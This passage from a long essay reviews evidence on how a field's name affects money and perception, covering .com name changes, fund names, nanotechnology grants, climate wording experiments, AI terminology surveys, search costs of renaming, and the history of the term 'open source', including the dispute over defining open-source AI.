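This method removes the general rise in share prices, so the boom alone can't explain the result. But it doesn't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the news in the announcement. A company that adds ".com" to its name may be telling investors that it plans to sell online, and they may be paying for that plan. Firms with hardly any internet business had similar gains, which is evidence against this explanation but not decisive, because their plans to sell online would surprise investors most.

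Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the company's plans by comparing cosmetic name changes with those accompanied by other strategic investments. Share prices and trading rose after ".com" announcements in general, but significantly more when the company was also making such investments. This is compatible with the earlier paper, which sorted firms by the internet business they had rather than by what they did alongside the change. Together, the two papers suggest that the name had some value by itself and more when the company made other changes too.

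Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005), in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*, found that once internet shares crashed, investors rewarded companies for taking ".com" out of their names. The suffix had helped companies while investors were excited about the internet but became a liability when that excitement faded, much as the label "artificial intelligence" did when the Lisp machine market collapsed.

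Rau, who worked on both papers, explains on his website that investors in hot markets buy firms with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry. Outside such markets, a new name seems to do very little. Mase's *The impact of name changes on company value* (2009) reports that earlier American research found little effect, except in a small sample of dot-com companies. So the 74% figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary name change would do, even for a company.

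### Mutual funds with fashionable names

Mutual funds are a somewhat closer comparison for a research field, because the outcome measured is how much money people put in. Some funds change their names to match an investment style that has recently done well, such as buying shares in small companies. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Raghavendra Rau studied how much new money funds attracted after these changes. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain*, funds that took a "hot" name attracted new money equal to 30% of their size over the following year, 26% more (presumably percentage points) than funds that took a "cold" name. This happened whether or not the fund's returns had improved.

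The comparison is a good one because both groups had changed their names, so any publicity from a new name should have helped both. But the funds that moved towards a hot style or away from a cold one had also had an unusual outflow of about 5% in the year before. Their managers were changing names because business was bad, and the same problem arises with research fields. These managers may also have spent more on advertising, and some of the money might have come back anyway.

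### Grants for nanotechnology

*Selling science* (Lo, 2015) comes closest to measuring these effects for a research field, using nanotechnology grants that the National Science Foundation awarded from 1976 to 2005. Lo starts from the problem that a new field and its pioneers are both unknown. The pioneers can deal with this by working on the topics that excite everyone in the field, or by linking their work to several established fields so that more people understand it.

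Both strategies have drawbacks. A hypothetical chemist who proposes to study carbon nanotubes at the height of the excitement is easy to place but competes with many others proposing the same thing. If she says that her nanotubes will also help medicine, electronics and water treatment, she reaches a wider audience, but a reviewer may wonder what she actually works on. Lo found that balancing the two strategies brought in the most resources. The benefits of both shrank as nanotechnology became an accepted field, and less experienced scientists had more to gain or lose from them.

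This fits Rip and Voß's description of umbrella terms, in which a name gives researchers the most freedom early on. It does not show how much the word "nanotechnology" helped applicants, since the grants were all related to nanotechnology and had all been funded. The hypothetical funder described earlier was more likely to fund applicants with a fashionable label, but all its grants were the same size. Someone who looked only at the grants it awarded might therefore conclude that the label made no difference.

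*Research Policy*, the journal that published the article, printed a two-page correction in 2018. Anyone who wants to use the estimates should read it too.

### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Experiments avoid the problem of timing because researchers randomly assign who sees which name. For *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) surveyed 2,261 members of an American survey panel in the spring of 2009. They asked a random half whether "global warming" had been happening and the other half whether "climate change" had. The table shows the share of each half who at least leaned towards thinking it had.

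| | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% |

The overall difference is 6.3 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from Republicans. The small difference among independents could easily be due to chance. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that a cold winter seems to disprove "global warming" but not "climate change", and that "global warming" sounds more like something people caused. Democrats may have been unaffected because most already believed strongly, so a better name could do little to increase their belief.

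The experiment changed the claim as well as the name. One version asked whether the world's temperature "may have been going up", and the other whether it "may have been changing". Somebody who thinks temperatures go up and down naturally could honestly answer no to the first and yes to the second. Schuldt and colleagues accept that the two phenomena are technically distinct, but doubt that this explains the result, because education made no difference to the effect of the wording. That is a fair answer if only well-educated people know the technical distinction, but it is less convincing for "going up" and "changing", which everybody understands. Some of the 16 points among Republicans may therefore be a real difference of opinion about two different claims.

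They also searched the websites of 26 think tanks. Nine of the 12 conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while ten of the 14 liberal ones did the reverse. Both sides mostly used the term that the experiment suggests would help them, though a count of web pages doesn't show that this was why they chose it. If it was, a field that adopts a more persuasive name should expect its opponents to keep using the old one.

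### "Algorithm" and "artificial intelligence"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports a cleaner experiment on one of the names in this history, in which only the name of a decision-making system changed.

In Langer and colleagues' first study, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms and rated the thing it described. On a five-point scale for general capability, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01, "algorithm" 3.74, "machine learning" 3.69 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. "Computer" scored higher than all four, at 4.23. But the term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 particular tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting the weather. Langer and colleagues think the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every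 term as simply "not a human".

In the second study, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him maintenance work in a factory, and in the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. These are the average ratings of trust in the system for some of the terms, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris | Assigning his work |
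|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

When the task was to evaluate Chris, people trusted a machine least if it was called "artificial intelligence" and most if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model." The order was almost reversed for assigning work, where the statistical model came last. A name can evidently make a technology more credible for one use and less credible for another. The task affected trust much more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost two and a half points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, while the widest gap between two names for a machine was about 1.2 points.

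Each average comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the smaller gaps are less certain. The difference between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" in evaluating Chris was barely statistically significant, and the study made enough comparisons that one such result could be due to chance. The evidence for the advantage of "sophisticated statistical model" in that task is much stronger. Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern, but the name had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of procedural justice.

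The results give some support to researchers who avoided the term "artificial intelligence" to seem more trustworthy, although the respondents, from around 2021, had not been funders during the expert systems boom. The results also show that calling a system "artificial intelligence" made it sound more capable, an advantage these researchers gave up.

### Tests of "AI safety" and related names

Supporters of AI safety have argued about names for more than a decade, mostly from anecdotes about what officials or generals like to hear. *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is one of the few attempts to collect data. Rethink Priorities noted that the earlier debate had gone on "almost entirely in the absence of empirical data".

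Its surveys and experiments compared possible names for the movement's work. "Longtermism" did consistently badly, while people rather liked "global catastrophic risk reduction". They also generally preferred specific causes, such as "AI safety" and pandemic preparedness, to the broad names "effective altruism" and "longtermism". Some names, such as "effective giving", were popular on their own but less so once people read a description.

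These names do not all describe the same work, so people's preferences among them partly reflect which causes they like. Somebody who prefers "AI safety" to "longtermism" may care more about computers than about the distant future. To test the effect of relabelling, researchers would describe the same project to everyone but call it "AI safety" for some readers and "AI security" or "alignment" for others.

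Other recent research comes close without quite doing that. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. That gives some support to those who kept extinction out of the field's name, but the study compared themes rather than names. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported a poll of 1,007 likely American voters that asked about government oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. This doesn't show that "security" is a less popular word than "safety", because the eight questions described different policies as well as using different words. The YouGov poll on "super intelligence" asked only which name people preferred, and people can dislike a name without trusting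 the technology any less.

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the field, still listed large surveys of terminology among the projects worth doing. It also proposed testing whether people understand the distinctions between the terms once someone has explained them.

### From investors and survey respondents to grant reviewers

Investors' reactions to a name are poor evidence of how grant reviewers would react. Someone may buy a share because of its name without believing in the name, expecting another buyer to pay more soon, but a reviewer can't resell a proposal. Share prices can also all rise together, whereas grant proposals usually compete for a fixed budget.

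The main difference between survey respondents and reviewers is that respondents know much less. The people in Langer's second study had only a few sentences about Chris and one unexplained term, so they had to rely heavily on the term. A reviewer has perhaps fifteen pages on the project and years of experience with the methods. A chemist who reads "nanorods" can recognise the surface structures she was studying in 1985. Reviewers also often score a proposal on several criteria, which may weaken the effect of a name. Langer and colleagues suggest that their seven-question measure showed no effect because differences on individual questions cancelled out.

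This evidence suggests that a name affects investors and the public more than it affects an expert who reads the whole proposal. It may matter more at stages other than expert review. An official who sorts several hundred applications by title, or a legislator who votes on a budget line, is in roughly the same position as a survey respondent. The wording experiments are most relevant to these people, who also decide how much money reviewers can distribute.

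The effect on reviewers would not be hard to measure. With the applicants' permission, a funder could take proposals it had already decided on and prepare two versions of each that differed only in the name of the field, such as "AI safety" in one and "AI security" in the other. Half of a new set of reviewers would score one version, and half would score the other. Since the science would be the same, a consistent difference in scores could come only from the name or from chance.

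An experiment on real funding decisions would need many applications to detect the effect of a label. If the label raised the success rate from 15% to 25%, about 500 applications, half with the label, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. If it raised the rate only to 18%, the experiment would need nearly 5,000. The Alignment Project, which is large for its subject, received a little over 800. A three-point increase could therefore matter a lot to a field and still go undetected in any single programme.

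Neither experiment would show whether a name attracts new applicants or persuades a government to spend more. To test that, researchers need a name change whose timing is unrelated to the field's prospects. The changes that politicians imposed in Britain and the United States don't isolate the effect of a name, because Britain narrowed its AI institute's remit in the same announcement, and Trump's order applied to the whole executive branch at once, which left no federal agency to compare with. A funder that already planned to rename its programmes could rename half of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest, then compare the applications, the budgets and the kinds of people who applied. Some applicants would move from one half to the other, so the funder would have to count them separately.

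## What a new name costs, compared with defending the old one

When a field takes a new name, its old papers still use the old one. Researchers who join later have to find those papers, recognise that they are relevant, and explain to outsiders why the name changed. Defending the old name avoids some of this work but has other drawbacks.

### Finding the literature

A field's papers can be hard to collect when its name doesn't match the words researchers use. In 2005 and 2006 a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted a database of nanotechnology papers to study who was publishing what. In *Refining Search Terms for Nanotechnology* (2006), Porter, Youtie and colleagues compared two existing search queries on one year of the Web of Science, a large index of research papers. Each query found about 45,000 papers, but almost 30% of each set was missing from the other.

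Searching for words that begin with "nano" returns irrelevant records about sodium nitrite (NaNO2), plankton and the film *Nanook of the North*. It also misses relevant papers, because a chemist can write about fullerenes or self-assembly without using the prefix. Porter and colleagues therefore added seven more groups of terms. Some terms, such as certain "quantum" phrases, counted by themselves, while others, such as "self-assembly", counted only if the same record also contained a word that suggested work with molecules. The group sent its draft to about 75 nanoscientists, and the 19 who gave substantial answers proposed many terms to add or remove.

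A query like this also goes out of date. The first version did not include "graphene", a sheet of carbon one atom thick that was the subject of the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics. In *Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies*, Wang, Porter and colleagues (2019) considered about 135 new terms for a later version and judged many of them by reading samples of 20 abstracts. "Atomic layer deposition" appeared in 14,572 records, but only two of the 20 they read seemed to be about nanotechnology, so they left it out.

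The new query found 2.31 million records from 1991 to 2017. A search for the prefix "nano" alone found 1.51 million, missing about 35% of them. A search limited to the index's own nanotechnology category would have missed more than three-quarters.

These percentages depend on the long query being correct, although the team made many debatable choices about what to include. Renaming also doesn't explain all the missing papers, since some were by people who had never had a reason to use the word "nanotechnology". The change over time is more informative. In an earlier update of the query, less than 10% of the papers it found from 1990 had the prefix, compared with 76% of those from 2010. A student who knew only the newer word would have found most of the recent work but hardly any of the older work.

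The same thing happens when a field changes its name all at once. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year for ten years under one name and then adopts another. From then on, 80 papers a year use only the new name, 10 use only the old one, and 10 use both.

| Years since the change | Papers in total | Missed by searching for the new name | Missed by searching for the old name |
|---|---|---|---|
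| 5 | 1,500 | 70% | 27% |
| 20 | 3,000 | 40% | 53% |

After five years, a newcomer who knows only the new name misses 1,050 papers, 1,000 of them from before the change. Searching for both names would find everything, but the newcomer has to know that there are two. Following references from one paper to another would recover some of the missing papers, unless the people who wrote the newer papers had missed the older ones too.

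Keeping a diluted name causes the opposite trouble, because a search also turns up many irrelevant papers.

### Repeating work under a new label

A field with a diluted name already suffers from what psychologists call the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Renaming the field risks the reverse mistake, the "jangle fallacy", in which people assume that two names refer to different things when both refer to the same thing. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of "grit" and "conscientiousness", which researchers may measure with the same statement, "I finish whatever I begin".

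Psychology has a great many names that researchers can confuse. Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in one database of psychological tests. *A Fragmented Field* found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year, use most measures very few times, and show no sign of settling on a standard set. According to *Read My Lips*, the number of constructs in work psychology has more than doubled since 2013.

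To measure how much these names overlap, Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, studied 459 personality scales, sets of statements that people rate to measure a trait. They used a language model to convert each statement and label into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They found 164 possible jangle fallacies, which are pairs of scales with nearly the same content but clearly different labels.

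Wulff and Mata counted two scales as having the same content only if they were among the most similar 1% of pairs, or about 1,050 of the roughly 105,000 possible. Of these near-duplicates, 164, or about one in six, had clearly different names. Wulff and Mata admit that their thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. Part of the overlap also came from scales that reused the same statements, and all but seven of the 164 pairs had at least one statement in common.

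They also found 340 possible jingle fallacies, and reducing one kind of mistake tended to increase the other. When they regrouped the scales under 68 labels instead of 277, the possible jangle fallacies fell to 13, but 215 possible jingle fallacies remained. Researchers choosing between a diluted name and a new one face much the same trade-off.

Some psychologists think the critics worry too much about duplicate names. *Beyond redundancy* argues that shared terms can hide important differences, and that treating every new construct as redundant makes the problem worse. *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* points out that rival theories of psychopathy need different measures. The same defence applies to some new names for fields. "Intent alignment", for instance, distinguished one problem from several others that "alignment" also covered.

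None of these studies counted how often researchers repeated work because they did not recognise it under another name, though it is plausible that they do. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) say in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* that psychologists keep making new measures partly to promote their own brands and partly because existing ones are hard to find. If people create new names because they can't find the old work, and those names make it even harder to find, more people will create new names.

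### Suspicion and lost history

Outsiders may suspect that a field has changed its name to hide something. Tahan complained in 2006 that many companies promoted their products as nanotechnology, while companies that used nanoparticles in possibly hazardous ways, such as in cosmetics, did not advertise it. The second group avoided the word without replacing it, but a customer who found out would probably also have suspected them of hiding something.

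In *Three things that Synthetic Biology should learn from Nanotechnology*, Jones argued that public worry about a new technology is often more about trust than risk. When nobody can identify the risks in advance, people naturally ask whether they can trust the institutions in charge. If he is right, changing a name during a safety dispute could do harm even when the new name is more accurate. This is an inference from his argument, and a survey could easily test it by telling only some respondents that a project used to have another name.

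Newcomers also have more to learn when a field has had several names. Anyone reading about molecular manufacturing has to discover its other names, and the many replacements for "alignment" are at least as confusing. But an old name can need explaining too, which is why some programmers stopped saying "free software".

### From "free software" to "open source"

Richard Stallman founded the free software movement in the 1980s so that everyone could run a program, study and change it, and pass on copies. Newcomers kept assuming that "free" referred to the price, so the movement's supporters had to keep explaining that they meant "free as in freedom, not free as in beer".

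That account comes from *How I coined the term 'open source'* (Peterson, 2018). Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, thought of "open source software" in early 1998, while Netscape was preparing to release its web browser's code and the programmer Eric Raymond was advising the company. Drexler liked the term, but a friend in marketing thought "open" was already overused.

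Peterson was not a programmer and had little influence with the people she needed to persuade. At a meeting on 5 February, her ally Todd Anderson used the phrase while talking about something else. A few minutes later somebody else used it, apparently without noticing. Raymond then promoted it to the press, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly promoted it to business. By the end of the month Netscape was using it.

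Peterson writes that politics had nothing to do with the change. The Open Source Initiative (2006), which Raymond and Bruce Perens founded that February to look after the term, however, writes in its history that people at the meeting wanted to distinguish their approach from the "philosophically- and politically-focused label 'free software'". In a comment below Peterson's article, someone who is evidently Raymond writes that he thought of the effort as marketing but rarely said so, because the other programmers disliked the word.

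Peterson believes the new name helped the idea spread quickly into business, and recalls that every week another company announced plans to take part. But Netscape decided to release its code before the name existed, and magazines such as *Forbes* were already writing about Linux, a free operating system. The name probably made it easier for companies to join a movement that had already begun to attract them.

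The change also split the movement. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that the two terms cover almost the same programs, but he refuses to use "open source" because it stands for practical advantage rather than freedom. He writes that some of its supporters saw the term as a way to appeal to business executives without raising questions of right and wrong. For a customer choosing a program, the two names are close to a jangle fallacy (treating one thing as two because it has two names), but Stallman cares most about the difference in values.

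### Defending "open source" without owning it

Raymond and Perens first tried to protect "open source" with a trademark. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* said the new organisation's mission was to "own and defend" the trademark. Perens had applied for it while working with another non-profit and paid the fee himself. Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative gives up on trademark* reported that he then assigned it to Raymond, but that the non-profit said it was still the owner.

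The quarrel turned out not to matter, because the application had lapsed. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* announced this in June 1999 and said the American trademark office would almost certainly have refused the application because the phrase was too descriptive. The office rejected "open source hardware" for the same reason in 2013. *Open source hardware trademark application rejected* explains that a trademark identifies who made a product, so letting one seller own the ordinary description of a type of product would be unfair to the others. Peterson had wanted a phrase that newcomers would understand at once, which made it nearly impossible to own. A more unusual word like "zettatechnology" might have been easier to register, but hardly anybody wanted to use it.

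The Open Source Initiative (OSI) offered a certification mark, "OSI Certified", and asked people not to buy software described as open source that did not meet its definition. Mitchell (2020), in *Open Source Property*, found that OSI still owned "open source" only as part of longer registered marks.

The definition worked better. Perens had drafted guidelines for Debian, a version of Linux, whose developers adopted them in 1997. The Open Source Initiative removed the references to Debian and published the result as the Open Source Definition. Since 1999 it has also kept a list of licences that meet the definition. It says that governments and standards bodies refer to this list, and that the definition has hardly changed apart from one clause added in 2004.

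OSI is describing its own success here, but there is good reason to believe it. Whether software is open source depends mostly on its licence, which anybody can compare with the definition. A company that is unsure can choose a licence from the list. This works without a court as long as enough customers and programmers care about the list.

People still challenge OSI's claim to the term "open source". *OSI really did initiate open source* describes a recent argument with David Heinemeier Hansson of the software company 37signals, who said that OSI had failed to get the trademark because people were already using the phrase widely in another sense. A company called Caldera announced an "open source code model" in 1996, which is some evidence of earlier use. The article disputes his account of the history but also invites 37signals to use a separate name, "Fair Source". Fair Source licences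 let people read the code but not compete with its owner until the code becomes open source.

### The dispute over open-source AI

AI models were harder to fit into the definition than ordinary software. A programmer who wants to change an ordinary program needs its source code. An AI model also depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data. OSI therefore had to decide which of these a developer must share before calling a model open source.

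The Open Source Initiative spent two years defining open source AI, with support from the Sloan Foundation and more than 100 participants from 27 countries, and approved the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*, the definition requires developers to share the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the code they used to build the dataset. They must also share the training data or, if they can't distribute it, enough detail for somebody else to reproduce it.

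Two headlines described this compromise in opposite ways. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) emphasised what developers could withhold, while OODA Loop's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* emphasised what they had to disclose. OODA Loop also noted that Meta's models did not qualify, although Meta was one of the largest companies giving away its weights.

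Many supporters of open source thought the definition was too weak. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists their main objections. Some wanted OSI to require open training data, some thought "open source" should never apply to AI, and some feared that extending the term to AI would make it useless. A year later Perens, who had drafted the original guidelines, was still among the critics. OSI replied that version 1.0 was a necessary starting point and that it could change the definition later.

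After OSI had spent 25 years protecting the term "open source" from dilution, critics accused it of diluting the term. Refusing to define open-source AI was also risky, because companies would have kept using the phrase to suit themselves. Some writers avoid the dispute by using a narrower name. Wulff and Mata, for example, write about "open-weight models", a term that doesn't imply that the data is open.

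### What each strategy requires

The table compares a new name with the two ways in which OSI tried to defend one.

| | Authority | Money | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a new name | Promoters whom the intended audience already trusts | Little at first, but researchers later spend time on searching and explaining | A few people can begin, but many others have to follow |
| Publishing a definition | A body that people trust to decide borderline cases | Staff and meetings for as long as the term matters | Wide support, which the body has to win again when the technology changes |
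| Registering a trademark | Approval from a government office | Application fees and the cost of enforcement | Less about what the term means, but a clear owner |

A new name looks like the easiest option because its promoters do so little of the work it requires. The people at the meeting that adopted "open source" treated the name as a minor matter, and Peterson says it took up only about a tenth of her notes. Extending the definition to AI later took two years and more than 100 people, and the result was still disputed.

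Both strategies depend on authority, but of slightly different kinds. Raymond and O'Reilly could make a new name familiar because journalists, programmers and companies listened to them. To defend it, OSI also needed its list of licences, which other people found useful. Drexler's group had neither advantage, so publishing a better definition could not have stopped a chemist from using "nanotechnology". Peterson belonged to both efforts, so her skill at choosing words is unlikely to explain the difference. Companies also had an immediate use for open-source software, while nobody could yet buy anything made by molecular manufacturing.

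"AI safety" and "alignment" would be harder to defend than "open source" because nobody can check whether a model is safe or aligned by reading a short document. Researchers could publish a definition, but they have no equivalent of open source's list of approved licences. Funders such as the Alignment Project have more power over these words, but their definitions apply only to people who want their money, and even those people can use the words differently elsewhere.
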